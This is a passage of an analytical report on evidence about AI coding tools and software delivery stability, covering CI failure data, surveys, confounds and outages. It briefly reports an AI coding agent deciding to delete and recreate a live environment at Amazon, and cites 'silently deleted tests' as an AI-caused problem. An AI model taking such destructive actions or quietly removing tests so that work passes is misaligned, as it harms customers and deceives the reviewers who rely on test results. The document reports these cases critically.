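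Machine capacity has to grow too. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 7.4 billion in September, and that GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year. GitHub's CI service, Actions, now runs 124 million jobs a day, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Smith's *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (2026) links five outages in one month to the growth of Actions and Copilot. When a shared CI service goes down, its customers can't use it to test changes, including urgent repairs.

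Companies can mostly solve this problem with money, but many haven't planned for the expense. CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 450 IT leaders in the UK, France and Germany. Its *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026) reports that 51% budgeted nothing for failed builds, production incidents or rollbacks when they estimated the cost of AI-assisted delivery.

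### CI results in September 2025

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (February 2026) is based on more than 28 million workflow runs from September 2025. The average number of daily runs rose by 59% in a year, but the median team's rose by only 4%.

A few very busy customers can raise an average a lot. One organisation ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly 13% of all runs in the dataset, and the ten busiest together account for more than a quarter. In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley raises this problem and also doubts CircleCI's conclusion that the top 5% of teams have learned to turn AI's speed into shipped software. That group's average run lasts six seconds, which is hardly long enough to compile and test anything.

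The median team's runs rose 15% on feature branches and fell 7% on the main branch. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. DEVOPSdigest's *Git Shipping Faster* gives 82.15% for the previous edition, so the failure rate rose from about 18% to 29%. The median time to recover from a failed run was 72 minutes, 13% longer than a year earlier.

CircleCI concludes that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix. But it didn't measure how much AI each team used, so its data can't show that AI was the cause.

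The recovery figure is also less alarming than it looks, because it covers all branches. Recovery time rose from 64 minutes to nearly 80 on feature branches but fell slightly, to 59.2 minutes, on the main branch, where a broken build holds up the whole team.

CircleCI's *The 2024 State of Software Delivery* (2024) defines recovery as the time between a failed build and the next successful run, whether or not anyone is working on the fault. If a run fails at 6 p.m. and the developer fixes it at 9 a.m. the next day, the recovery time is fifteen hours. CircleCI attributes the slower recovery to the difficulty of debugging unfamiliar code. Developers who supervise several agents at once might also leave a failed branch for longer before returning to it.

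The failure rate can't show whether tests are keeping pace, because it leaves out the defects they miss. If 29 of every 100 runs fail, the tests may be catching 29 defects out of 30, or 29 out of 58. Some runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a download that times out.

### The improvement during 2026

Thoughtworks, which sponsored the February report, concluded that the bottleneck had moved permanently from writing code to integrating it. But the success rate on the main branch then rose six points to 76.7% in CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), which covers more than 20 million runs from March 2026. Some of that improvement could come from slight differences in how the two reports filter workflows and identify main branches. Compared with March 2025, the median team's runs were up 7.7% on feature branches and unchanged on the main branch.

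CircleCI's third-quarter update uses more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, which announced the update in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports that the main-branch success rate had recovered from its five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. It also reports that runs were finishing faster even though each contained more checks. It does not give the new success rate or recovery time.

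This is evidence against reading the September 2025 results as proof that AI-written code breaks builds. @IT reports that the share of GitHub PRs started by agents rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. CircleCI's customers are a different population, but their use of agents probably grew too. If more AI-written code inevitably meant more failed builds, the success rate should have kept falling. Better models may have helped, and so may agents that run the tests before submitting a change.

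Successful runs increased, but most teams did not merge much faster. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40%, compared with 17% on the main branch. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, while the busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median. CircleCI suggests that teams are using AI to start more work rather than to finish more.

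CircleCI counts workflows, not unfinished changes, so more activity on feature branches doesn't necessarily mean more unfinished work, though that is a reasonable reading. Activity would also rise if a developer asked an agent for three versions of a feature and threw two away, or if an agent pushed its work after every small edit and triggered a new run each time.

CircleCI's second-quarter report includes a related measure, the number of feature-branch runs for each run on the main branch. The median was 3.9, and the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs averaged 1.3. CircleCI presents a low ratio as efficient because each additional run takes time and computing power, but a team that barely tests its changes before merging would also have a low ratio.

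### Failed CI runs and failed deployments

CircleCI calls its success rate and recovery time "stability indicators", but they differ from DORA's delivery stability. A failed CI run normally stops a change before deployment, so it does not count towards DORA's change fail rate. CircleCI points out that a failed run can be good news.

CI failures and production failures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the shop adds thorough tests for its discount codes. More CI runs will fail, but fewer faulty discounts will reach customers. If the team later deletes the tests that fail most often, its CI success rate will rise, but customers will get more faulty discounts.

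A broken main branch can still harm delivery, because the team can't safely deploy from it. If the checkout page fails in production while the main branch is broken, the team has to delay the hotfix or deploy it without the usual tests. CI failures can therefore lengthen DORA's lead time and recovery time without adding a failed deployment. Counting the defects that reached production requires deployment and incident records.

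### What staging leaves out

Tests run in a staging environment can miss failures that depend on production conditions, such as real traffic. For example, a test might use a single-use discount code twice in a row and confirm that the shop refuses the second attempt. In production, two people who share a code might place orders at nearly the same moment. If the shop checks both orders before it records either, both people get the discount.

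Heavy traffic also exposes rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 100,000, a staging run of 500 test orders has about a 0.5% chance of triggering it. A shop with 200,000 orders a day would see it about twice a day.

Production data are messier than test data. Staging often contains a small set of invented records, partly because companies can't freely copy their customers' details. The production database may hold ten-year-old discount codes with stray spaces or no expiry date, which new code isn't written to handle.

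Each environment also has its own configuration, such as passwords, server addresses and limits. If a developer adds a new setting to staging but forgets to add it to production, the change passes every test and then fails as soon as the team deploys it.

Dependencies, the outside services that software relies on, also behave differently in testing than in real use. A payment company's test service might approve every card immediately, while its real service declines some cards, responds slowly on busy days and may send the same confirmation twice.

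Thoughtworks writes that AI-generated code is prone to failures of this kind. In its experience with clients, such code can pass unit tests, which check one small part of a program, and then fail when it has to work with shared state, old interfaces or unwritten agreements between services. Thoughtworks gives no numbers, and code written by people fails in these ways too. But the claim is plausible, because an AI tool usually has access to the code but not the running system.

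### Tests written by the same AI

Developers increasingly ask the AI tool that wrote a change to write the tests for it too. A test compares the program's output with an expected result, which researchers call an oracle. If the AI takes the expected result from the code instead of the requirement, the test will pass even if the code is wrong. Suppose a shop wants 10% off the price of the goods, but the AI also applies the discount to the delivery charge. It may then write a test with the same wrong total as the expected result, and the test will pass.

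*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) studied AI-generated tests across a range of programming tasks. When a model wrote tests after writing faulty code, fault detection was only 14%, significantly lower than when it generated the tests independently. The tests contained the same mistake as the code, so they did not detect it.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) distinguishes effective tests, which fail on the buggy code and pass on the corrected version, from misguided tests, which do the reverse. Only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code were effective. Models designed to reason at length tended to write more misguided tests than other models when given buggy code, but also more effective tests when given corrected code. Most tests of a program never touch the faulty part, and one effective test is enough to expose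 a bug, so the tests could find more than 3% of bugs.

Teams often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that they execute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, a replication from 2026, found that coverage was a good guide to bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from buggy code. In one example, a model was given a faulty function for comparing two pieces of text and wrote a test that required the faulty behaviour. A team that demands 90% coverage from its agents could therefore get tests that execute nearly every line but require faulty behaviour.

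*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined code generated by five models and found that tests caught more faults when the model based them on a written description of what the program should do. The expected results were still too unreliable to use without a person checking them. That check takes time, though reading ten expected totals for a discount is much quicker than reading the code that calculates them.

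These studies mostly concern new tests for new code. A change to an established product must also pass tests that people wrote earlier, which don't share the new code's mistakes. Even a test that only records the code's current behavior will catch a later change that alters that behavior by accident. But the older tests protect a team only if they stay in place. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Kim lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems that AI has caused. A reviewer who sees only that the test run passed won't notice that some tests are missing.

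### Approving a change on sandbox results

Many coding agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run code without affecting anything else. CircleCI sells one that returns results in under 30 seconds, compared with about five minutes for a full CI run. An agent can use it to fix routine faults before review, which saves reviewers time. But a sandbox usually resembles production even less than staging does.

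The value of a pass in the sandbox depends on who wrote the tests. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are defective, and sound changes always pass. If independent tests catch nine of the ten defective changes, 91 changes pass and about 1% of those are defective. If the tests repeat the code's mistakes and catch only 14% of the defects, as in Konstantinou's study, 98.6 changes pass on average and about 8.7% of those are defective, only slightly less than the 10% before testing.

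Passing sandbox tests may still be enough for some changes. If an agent corrects the spelling on a help page, the sandbox covers nearly everything that could go wrong, and the team can easily reverse the change. But if the agent changes how payments are recorded, the likely faults involve simultaneous orders, old records and the payment company's real service. If the team approved that change on sandbox results alone, it would first test those conditions on customers. The team would need independent tests, a person who checks the expected results, and a way to release the change gradually.

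### Limiting the damage after release

In a gradual release, a team gives a small share of users the new version and compares their error rate with everyone else's before extending the release. Suppose an online shop takes 6,000 orders an hour, a new version makes every checkout fail, and monitoring needs ten minutes to detect the problem. In that time, 1,000 orders fail if all customers have the new version, compared with 50 if only 5% have it.

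Subtle faults are harder to catch this way. The new version handles 300 orders an hour when 5% of customers are on it. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, the version must run for about ten hours to give a 95% chance that the fault occurs even once, and a single failed order might go unnoticed. A team that deploys ten times a day can't give each version ten hours by itself. As change volume rises, the team must either watch each version for less time or release changes in larger batches.

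A feature flag is a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new deployment. If the new code for discounts malfunctions, the shop can switch off that feature and keep the nine working changes from the same deployment. But flags also make testing harder, because ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and few teams test more than a handful.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the share of failed orders, crosses a limit. It can react within minutes at night, when a person might take an hour. But it only responds to what the team measures, so a discount that is off by a cent would probably not trigger it. Restoring old code also doesn't refund customers or repair records that the faulty version already altered.

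All three methods depend on checks that continue after deployment. In CircleCI's second-quarter data, code pushes triggered nearly all of the median team's CI activity. Among the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs, about a third had other triggers, including scheduled tests and checks after deployment. The typical team's CI system seldom checks a change again once it is live, though the team may monitor production with other tools.

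None of these methods prevents a defect from reaching production, and their effect on the change fail rate depends partly on how the team records failures. Under DORA's definition, a deployment that the team rolls back counts as failed, even if the fault affected only 50 orders. If the team turns off a feature flag instead, it may not record a failure. Its change fail rate could then improve even though its code and tests are no better.

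In DORA's 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in team performance where respondents more often used version control to undo changes, and DORA found no substantiated gain where they rarely did. DORA suspects that being able to undo changes quickly matters more when AI produces them in large batches.

The finding concerns reverting code in version control, which developers can do long before a change reaches users, so it is not direct evidence about automatic rollback in production, gradual release or feature flags. The outcome measured was respondents' own view of how well their team worked together, not how often its deployments failed. DORA states that relying on rollback "does not directly reduce instability". People may revert often because their team recovers well from mistakes or because it makes many.

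## Failures, incidents and rework in production

If more defects get past review and testing, companies should see more incidents, bug reports and repair work. Faros and several surveys report increases in all of these. But deployment failure rates have moved in both directions at more than 500 companies that another firm tracks, while AI has come to write about half of the code.

### What Faros counted

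Faros's 2026 report compares production figures, like PR counts, between each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI adoption.

| Measure | Definition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per PR | Incidents divided by merged PRs | +242.7% |
| Monthly incidents | Incidents in a month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | Bugs divided by developers | +54% |
| Bugs per PR | Bugs divided by PRs | +28.7% |
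| Reopened tickets | Percentage of tickets that teams reopen after marking them complete | +12.6% |
| Code churn | Lines deleted in a quarter divided by lines added, for merged code | +861% |

On its website, Faros defines an incident as an outage, security event or system failure that reaches real users. Faros claims in the report that the probability of an incident for each merged PR has more than tripled, but corrects this on its website. The figure is a ratio of incidents to merged PRs, not a probability, because one PR can be linked to several incidents and some incidents have nothing to do with the latest merge.

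None of these measures is divided by the number of deployments, so none is DORA's change fail rate or rework rate. The closest equivalent to change fail rate would be incidents per deployment. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and weekly deployments fell by about 11%, but these figures come from different groups of teams. If they applied to the same teams, incidents per deployment would have risen by about 77%.

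The 242.7% rise in incidents per PR is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Incidents rose by 57.9% and developers merged 16.2% more PRs, which implies only about 36% more incidents per PR. For the 242.7% figure to fit the rise in incidents, the number of PRs must have fallen by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46). The two bug figures agree much better, since the same calculation gives 33% more bugs per PR and Faros reports 28.7%.

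Averaging percentages across teams could explain the gap. For example, if one team goes from 1 incident per 1,000 PRs to 6 (up 500%) and another goes from 20 to 19 (down 5%), the average change is a rise of about 248%. But together the teams went from 21 incidents per 2,000 PRs to 25, a rise of 19%. If Faros averaged its teams' percentages this way, the 242.7% is a poor measure of how many more failures users experienced. The 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is a better measure.

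The average PR in this dataset also grew by 51.3%, so if risk is proportional to changed lines, bugs per PR would have risen by about half even with no decline in quality. They rose by 28.7%, which implies about 15% fewer bugs per changed line. Incidents per changed line would have fallen by about 10% if the 36% increase per PR is correct, but more than doubled if the 242.7% increase is correct. Faros has not adjusted its figures for PR size but intends to examine whether larger PRs account for most of the deterioration.

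Code churn and DORA's rework rate measure different things. The online shop's churn jumps when it retires an old payment system and deletes 5,000 lines, although nothing needed repair. An urgent one-line deployment to correct a wrong discount raises its rework rate but hardly changes its churn. Faros recommends checking when developers wrote the deleted lines, because only deletions of recent code would suggest rework. Without that information, the 861% rise in churn is not evidence of more repairs in production.

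The rise in reopened tickets is smaller. A team that used to reopen 10% of its tickets would now reopen about 11.3%. Work restarts, which are tasks that return to development from a later stage, rose by 13.8% per developer. Both measures include problems that testers caught before release. Faros has since published a third-quarter report, *The Speed Trap* (2026), and advertises a 66.7% rise in restarts per developer, based on its new research.

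### The "9% to 54%" misreading

In its 2025 data, Faros found 9% more bugs per developer as AI adoption grew. That figure and the 54% from 2026 are both percentage increases, from two datasets with different starting points. People often misread them as a defect rate that rose from 9% to 54%.

If the developers in both datasets had 10 bugs each per quarter when their teams used little AI, the number would have risen to 10.9 in the first dataset and 15.4 in the second. The 54% increase in the second dataset does not mean that 54% of changes, or of AI-written code, are defective. Developers in the second dataset could still have had fewer bugs than those in the first, if they started from 5 per quarter and rose to 7.7.

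Faros encourages the misreading by setting the two figures side by side and calling the difference a "concerning acceleration", even though it warns against reading a precise trend into the two studies.

### What engineers and managers report

Harness (2026) published another survey in March, *The State of DevOps Modernization 2026*. The research firm Coleman Parkes questioned 700 engineers and managers at large enterprises in five countries. Harness sells software for testing, securing and deploying code, and it recommends automating more of those steps to fix the problems it found.

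Among people who use AI coding tools several times a day, 45% deploy to production daily or faster, compared with 32% of daily users and 15% of weekly users. Of these very frequent users, 69% said their teams have deployment problems at least "frequently" when AI-generated code is involved, compared with 58% of all respondents. The 58% includes the very frequent users, so the gap between them and everyone else must be wider than 11 points. If they made up a third of the sample, for example, the figure for everyone else would be about 52%.

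The 69% is a share of people, so it doesn't show what share of deployments fail. At the same change fail rate, a team that deploys every working day has five times as many failures as one that deploys once a week, and could reasonably call its problems frequent. Harness also asked only about deployments that involve AI-generated code, so its figure can't show whether deployments without it go better.

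Very frequent users estimated that their teams take an average of 7.6 hours to resolve a production incident, 21% longer than the 6.3 hours estimated by occasional users. This difference is harder to attribute to more frequent deployment. Engineers may take longer to debug code they didn't write. But few people know their team's average precisely, and teams with more complicated systems may both use AI more and take longer to repair failures.

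Among very frequent users, 51% said code quality or efficiency problems had increased since they adopted the tools, and 53% said the same of vulnerabilities and security incidents. The press release is about growing instability, but on each measure nearly half of these users reported no increase.

Two smaller surveys of 200 people each have produced more dramatic numbers. Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review* covers a survey of US technology managers by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. In the survey, 94% of respondents rated AI-generated code above human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents after it shipped. Both can be true, since code can look tidy and still fail, and incidents can increase simply because there is more code. The survey also found that 82% reported at least one production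 failure tied to AI-generated code in six months. This is almost unavoidable when two thirds of respondents say AI writes or significantly reworks between 51% and 75% of their weekly code.

Lightrun (2026), which sells tools for inspecting running software, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production after it passes quality checks or staging. Some coverage turned this into "almost half of AI-generated code fails in production". The number comes from a poll of managers, not from measurements of the code. Lightrun's announcement gives no equivalent figure for code that people wrote, so the 43% figure doesn't show that AI made debugging more common.

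### Companies where failure rates fell or held steady

DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, calculates change failure rates from rollbacks and failed releases. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations. AI wrote 24% of their code in the last quarter of 2025 and 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

Such a rapid rise in AI's share of code helps test whether AI-written changes fail more often. Suppose 4% of human-written changes and 8% of AI-written changes fail, and AI's share of changes equals its share of code. A company whose AI share rose in line with the average would see its overall failure rate rise from about 5.0% to 6.1% in two quarters. If AI-written changes were that much riskier everywhere, failure rates should have risen at most companies.

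DX found that failure rates went up at some companies and down at others. In *AI in engineering*, DX's podcast about the report, DX scientist Brian Houck says he thinks the outcome depends on how a company uses the tools and on the kind of software it builds. He rejects the idea that AI as a whole drives failure rates in either direction.

DX reports large differences between companies, with changes of up to three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. A company that started at the benchmark could end up at 7%, with 75% more failures per deployment, or at 1%, with 75% fewer. DX says AI has amplified this volatility but did not create it.

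Some of the volatility may be due to chance. A company that makes 200 deployments a quarter with a true failure rate of 4% expects 8 failures, but could easily have 5 one quarter and 11 the next. Its measured rate would move by three percentage points or more between two quarters roughly one time in six by chance alone. A company with 2,000 deployments would almost never see such a move. Without the number of deployments at each company, it is hard to tell which ones really improved or got worse.

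The podcast describes how much companies differ rather than how much the average rate changed, so there could still be a small overall increase. DX also acknowledges that its company-level figures hide differences between teams, and that its customers are unusually interested in measuring and improving engineering. These limits weaken the case that AI is harmless, but they don't support the claim that heavier AI use makes deployments fail more often everywhere.

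In the same data, DX found that developers' rating of code maintainability, meaning how comfortable they feel changing the code, rose by 3.8%, while their confidence that a change won't break something in production fell by 6.1%. The two measures normally move together. The lower confidence may be justified, or developers may just feel less sure of code they haven't read closely.

DX and Faros disagree most clearly about strong engineering organisations. In *AI-assisted engineering*, DX's report for the first quarter of 2026, Reock writes that there is no "average experience" of AI, and that it helps some companies improve quality while quality degrades at others. This fits DORA's description of AI as an amplifier. Faros says that companies with mature practices and good DORA scores deteriorated like everyone else, but it gives no separate figures for them.

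Part of the disagreement may come from comparing rates with counts. If a strong company's failure rate falls from 4% to 3% while its deployments rise by 50%, DX records an improvement, but the company has 12.5% more failed deployments (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125).

Faros's 2025 data also contain evidence in AI's favour. Developers merged 98% more PRs but had only 9% more bugs, which implies about 45% fewer bugs per PR. They completed 21% more tasks, so bugs per task fell by about 10%. These estimates assume the averages describe similar teams, and smaller tasks would lower bugs per task without any gain in quality. Dubach, who writes about the economics of AI, adds that Faros's delivery metrics were unchanged that year, whereas DORA's 2025 survey found greater instability.

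### Amazon's disputed outages

Reporters have linked AI tools to several failures at Amazon, which makes the AI coding tool Kiro and encourages its engineers to use such tools. Amazon disputes most of these accounts, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as "caused by AI".

In the first case, a cost calculator for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let the AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

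Amazon confirmed a limited disruption to one service in one region but called it user error. GeekWire, a technology news site, quotes Amazon as saying that a misconfigured role was at fault and that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The role (a set of permissions) evidently let Kiro do more than it should have. Both accounts can be accurate. Tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but a person with the same permissions might never have chosen to delete a live environment. The failure is still relevant to AI adoption under Amazon's explanation, because companies that give agents broad permissions will take this risk more often.

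The second case was far more visible to customers. On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of about 120,000 lost orders. An outage on 5 March reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Tom's Hardware describes a six-hour disruption that Amazon attributed to a faulty code deployment.

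Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting that month mentioned a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. Fortune (2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Whoever removed it may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting an early guess.

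In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also denied that AWS was involved in these incidents and that Amazon had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. The 90-day tightening that The Safety Mag describes applies to critical code changes in general, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the denial about approval rules.

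Amazon's reply contradicts the briefing note less than it seems to, because a change can be AI-assisted without being AI-written, as when an engineer acts on an AI tool's advice but makes the change by hand. A study that looks for AI-written code in commits would classify this outage as human work, while DORA's survey score would count the same engineer as an AI user.

Some incident records omit the dispute. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states as fact that AI-assisted code changes caused outages in both Amazon's store and AWS, and attributes them to poor review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies the central claim. If the entry is wrong, researchers who use such entries to count AI incidents would repeat the error.

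Even an undisputed case would not show that AI makes outages more likely. If developers use AI for 80% of changes and it has no effect on risk, about 80% of change-related outages will still involve it. Comparing the risk requires the number of changes that worked with AI and the number that worked without it, and news reports rarely include either.

### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, outages hit so many large organisations within a week that people looked for a common cause. The Associated Press covered them in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). A later version, published by KSL as *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, gives the dates of the outages.

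| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, from a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the US stayed on the ground for over four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
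| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and other services were interrupted | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network went offline | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

United Airlines and Marriott had outages in the same week. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft said its own outage did not come from "AI / agents". Several of the failures began with an update or upgrade, which is consistent with too many hasty changes, but ordinary software work has always caused such outages.

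The Microsoft case shows how hard it is to trace a failure to a change. The company began deploying the defective fix in the summer, and the defect caused the outage months later, during a server upgrade. A study that used Alenezi's seven-day window would miss the fix and might attribute the outage to the upgrade. Outsiders also can't tell whether an AI tool helped write the fix, and Microsoft did not say what the fix was for.

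AI played an indirect part in at least one of the outages, the NSA's, according to the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, a rewrite of the Associated Press story, reports that Clayton blamed that outage on security patching. In October, researchers using AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Some systems then failed to restart properly.

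If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the NSA's outage by creating urgent work, without necessarily writing any of the code that failed. An organisation that bans AI coding tools would face the same rush of patches, and its failed deployments might increase too. A study that compares 2026 with an earlier year could easily attribute those failures to the AI coding tools adopted in between.

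## Confounds in the surveys and telemetry

DORA's surveys and Faros's telemetry both show more failures where people use more AI. But neither organisation decided who would use AI, so the teams that used it heavily may have differed from the others in ways that also affect stability. A factor that influences both AI adoption and stability, called a confound, can make AI appear to affect stability when it doesn't, or can exaggerate or hide a real effect.

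### How DORA compares similar people

If heavier AI users mostly work on new products and lighter users on old ones, the age of the product may explain any higher rate of failed deployments among the heavier users. DORA tries to adjust for such differences before estimating the effects of AI.

The researchers start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. DORA illustrates this with ice cream and shark attacks, which both become more common in hot weather because more people go to the beach and want ice cream. A diagram with arrows from temperature to both shows that the analyst should adjust for temperature. It also shows which factors the analyst should not adjust for because doing so can create a false association or remove a real one.

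DORA's 2024 diagram for AI included traits of the respondent, the company and the software. Its 2025 model was more detailed and included people's roles, ages and time on the team, the company's size and industry, whether people had the resources they needed, and how stable their priorities were. DORA also considered the software's age and importance and 15 working practices, including small batches.

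The researchers then check whether the diagram fits the answers. If nothing in the diagram links people's experience to their resources, for instance, the two should be unrelated in the survey. This check can expose a wrong diagram, but it could easily miss a hidden cause of both AI use and instability, because the diagram already links the two.

The last step is a regression, which estimates how instability varies with AI adoption while the other factors stay the same. In simplified form:

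instability = b₀ + b₁ × AI adoption + b₂ × service age + b₃ × resources + b₄ × stability of priorities + …

Here b₁ is the expected difference in instability between two people who are one unit apart in AI adoption but match on everything else in the equation. DORA's regression is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, which describes the values of b₁ that are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and then updates that prior with the survey answers.

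DORA centres the prior on zero to avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. In its published example, the prior gives about 61% of its weight to effects between −0.5 and 0.5 standard deviations. The chart of the 2025 results only runs up to 0.20, so such a wide prior does little to shrink them. A prior also can't correct for a confound, and neither can a larger sample, which would only make the estimate more precise around the same wrong value.

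### The limits DORA states

DORA uses John Stuart Mill's three conditions for causation. The two things must vary together, the cause must come first, and the analyst must account for other explanations. DORA is confident about the first condition. It concedes that it assumes the order of events because the survey captures only one moment, and that accounting for other explanations is "a highly theoretical exercise". It did not follow people over time or run an experiment.

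DORA also has to use one person's AI use as a proxy for their whole team's. It justifies this by assuming that people are more likely to do something if their team does it too. To illustrate, it simulated two countries with average heights of 6 feet 2 inches and 5 feet 6 inches, and compared one random person from each country 1,000 times. The person from the taller country was taller in 97.2% of the comparisons.

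The height example is generous because its eight-inch gap is almost three times the standard deviation within each country. With a one-inch gap, the person from the taller country would be taller only about 59% of the time. Nearly everyone in the 2025 survey used AI, so teams may differ much less in AI use than these countries do in height. DORA admits that smaller differences would make it easy to be fooled.

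The mismatch between person and team may also be systematic. On a team with frequent outages, the engineer on call might use AI all day to read error logs while nobody on the team uses it to write code. The survey would then pair heavy AI use with unstable delivery, although AI wrote none of the code that failed.

DORA's 2025 report includes a note explaining that it now speaks of comparisons instead of effects, to avoid giving "false assurances" about the underlying causes. In this wording, if two people share the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption will on average report more instability. But the main chart still shows "estimated effects", and the summary states that AI adoption increases instability. Harvey's review of the year also uses causal wording.

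Comparing people with the same processes creates a problem for testing the batch-size hypothesis. If an analyst compares heavy and light AI users only when their changes are the same size, the result excludes the failures that the hypothesis attributes to larger changes.

DORA's 2025 model includes small batches among its practices, but the published diagram puts the practices in a single box and doesn't show whether DORA adjusted for small batches when it estimated instability. If it didn't, larger batches could explain all of the association it found. Adjustment would rule out that explanation only to the extent that DORA's batch score measures batch size.

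### Internal platforms and reverse causation

In 2024, DORA found 14% lower stability among users of internal developer platforms, which shows why the assumed order matters. DORA suggested that platforms might encourage developers to experiment by making bad changes quick to repair. It also suggested that platforms might do too little to ensure quality, or that teams might neglect their tests.

Its remaining explanation was reverse causation. Teams with unstable delivery and high burnout may build platforms to solve those problems. Platforms would then correlate with instability without causing it.

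Unstable delivery could also lead teams to adopt AI. A team whose releases keep failing has good reason to try a tool that writes tests and explains old code. DORA's 2024 chapter on AI proposed that larger batches lowered stability and did not discuss reverse causation, although DORA used the same method to study platforms. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether a team became unstable after adopting AI or adopted AI because it was already unstable.

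Platform use was again associated with slightly higher instability in 2025. This time DORA called the instability a manageable trade-off for better overall performance, because a platform lets teams move fast and experiment. That may be right, but the 2025 survey also captured only one moment, so it is no better evidence than the earlier survey of which came first.

Platforms could also confound the AI results, since a company that invests in one new practice may invest in others. They are unlikely to explain much, because 89% of respondents had a platform in 2024. Suppose the share was 95% among heavier AI users and 83% among lighter ones. If platforms really lower stability by 14%, that 12-point difference would make the heavier users' stability about 1.7% lower (0.12 × 14%), even if AI had no effect.

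### Rival explanations and the direction of their bias

Only some confounds make AI look worse, and the same confound can bias a survey in one direction and a comparison over time in another. In the table, "more harmful" means that the confound would make AI appear to damage stability more than it does.

| Rival explanation | How AI would look in DORA's surveys | How AI would look in Faros's comparison over time |
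|---|---|---|
| Deadline pressure leads to more AI use and less testing | More harmful | More harmful |
| Layoffs leave fewer people, who rely on AI more | More harmful | More harmful |
| Teams with new products use more AI and have more failures | More harmful, though DORA considers the software's age | More harmful |
| Unstable teams turn to AI for help | More harmful | Often less harmful |
| Incident reporting improves as AI use grows | More harmful | More harmful |
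| The 2025 adoption score includes trust in AI | Less harmful | Not applicable |

A team with a fixed launch date may use AI to write code faster and also cut its testing short. More of its deployments would then fail even if the AI-written code was as good as other code. Harvey told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second. But if that pressure is the same for everyone, it can't explain a difference between heavy and light AI users.

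AI can also create deadline pressure. One person in DORA's 2025 interviews said that stakeholders now expect more work on shorter deadlines. If a team skips tests because AI raised its managers' expectations, the resulting failures are a consequence of adopting AI, even if the code was fine. Adjusting for deadlines would leave those failures out of AI's estimated effect and understate its harm.

Some employers pressure developers to use AI. ITPro's *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes* reports that four in ten developers in Atlassian's 2026 survey said they use AI more than necessary because they feel it is expected of them. Six in ten said their employer treats AI use as a measure of productivity. If the same employers also demand earlier releases, AI will look more harmful than it is.

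If developers ask a chatbot a few pointless questions to raise their usage figures, heavy and light users will differ less than those figures suggest. This would weaken any measured association between AI use and delivery outcomes, whether harmful or helpful. IT Masters Mag reports that only 42% of the leaders surveyed thought they had the right metrics to tell real benefits from mere activity.

Layoffs can increase both AI use and failures. The people who remain may use AI to cover the extra work, and the colleagues who best understood the code may have left. DORA considers company size, but that measure doesn't show whether a company with 5,000 employees had 4,000 or 7,000 a year earlier.

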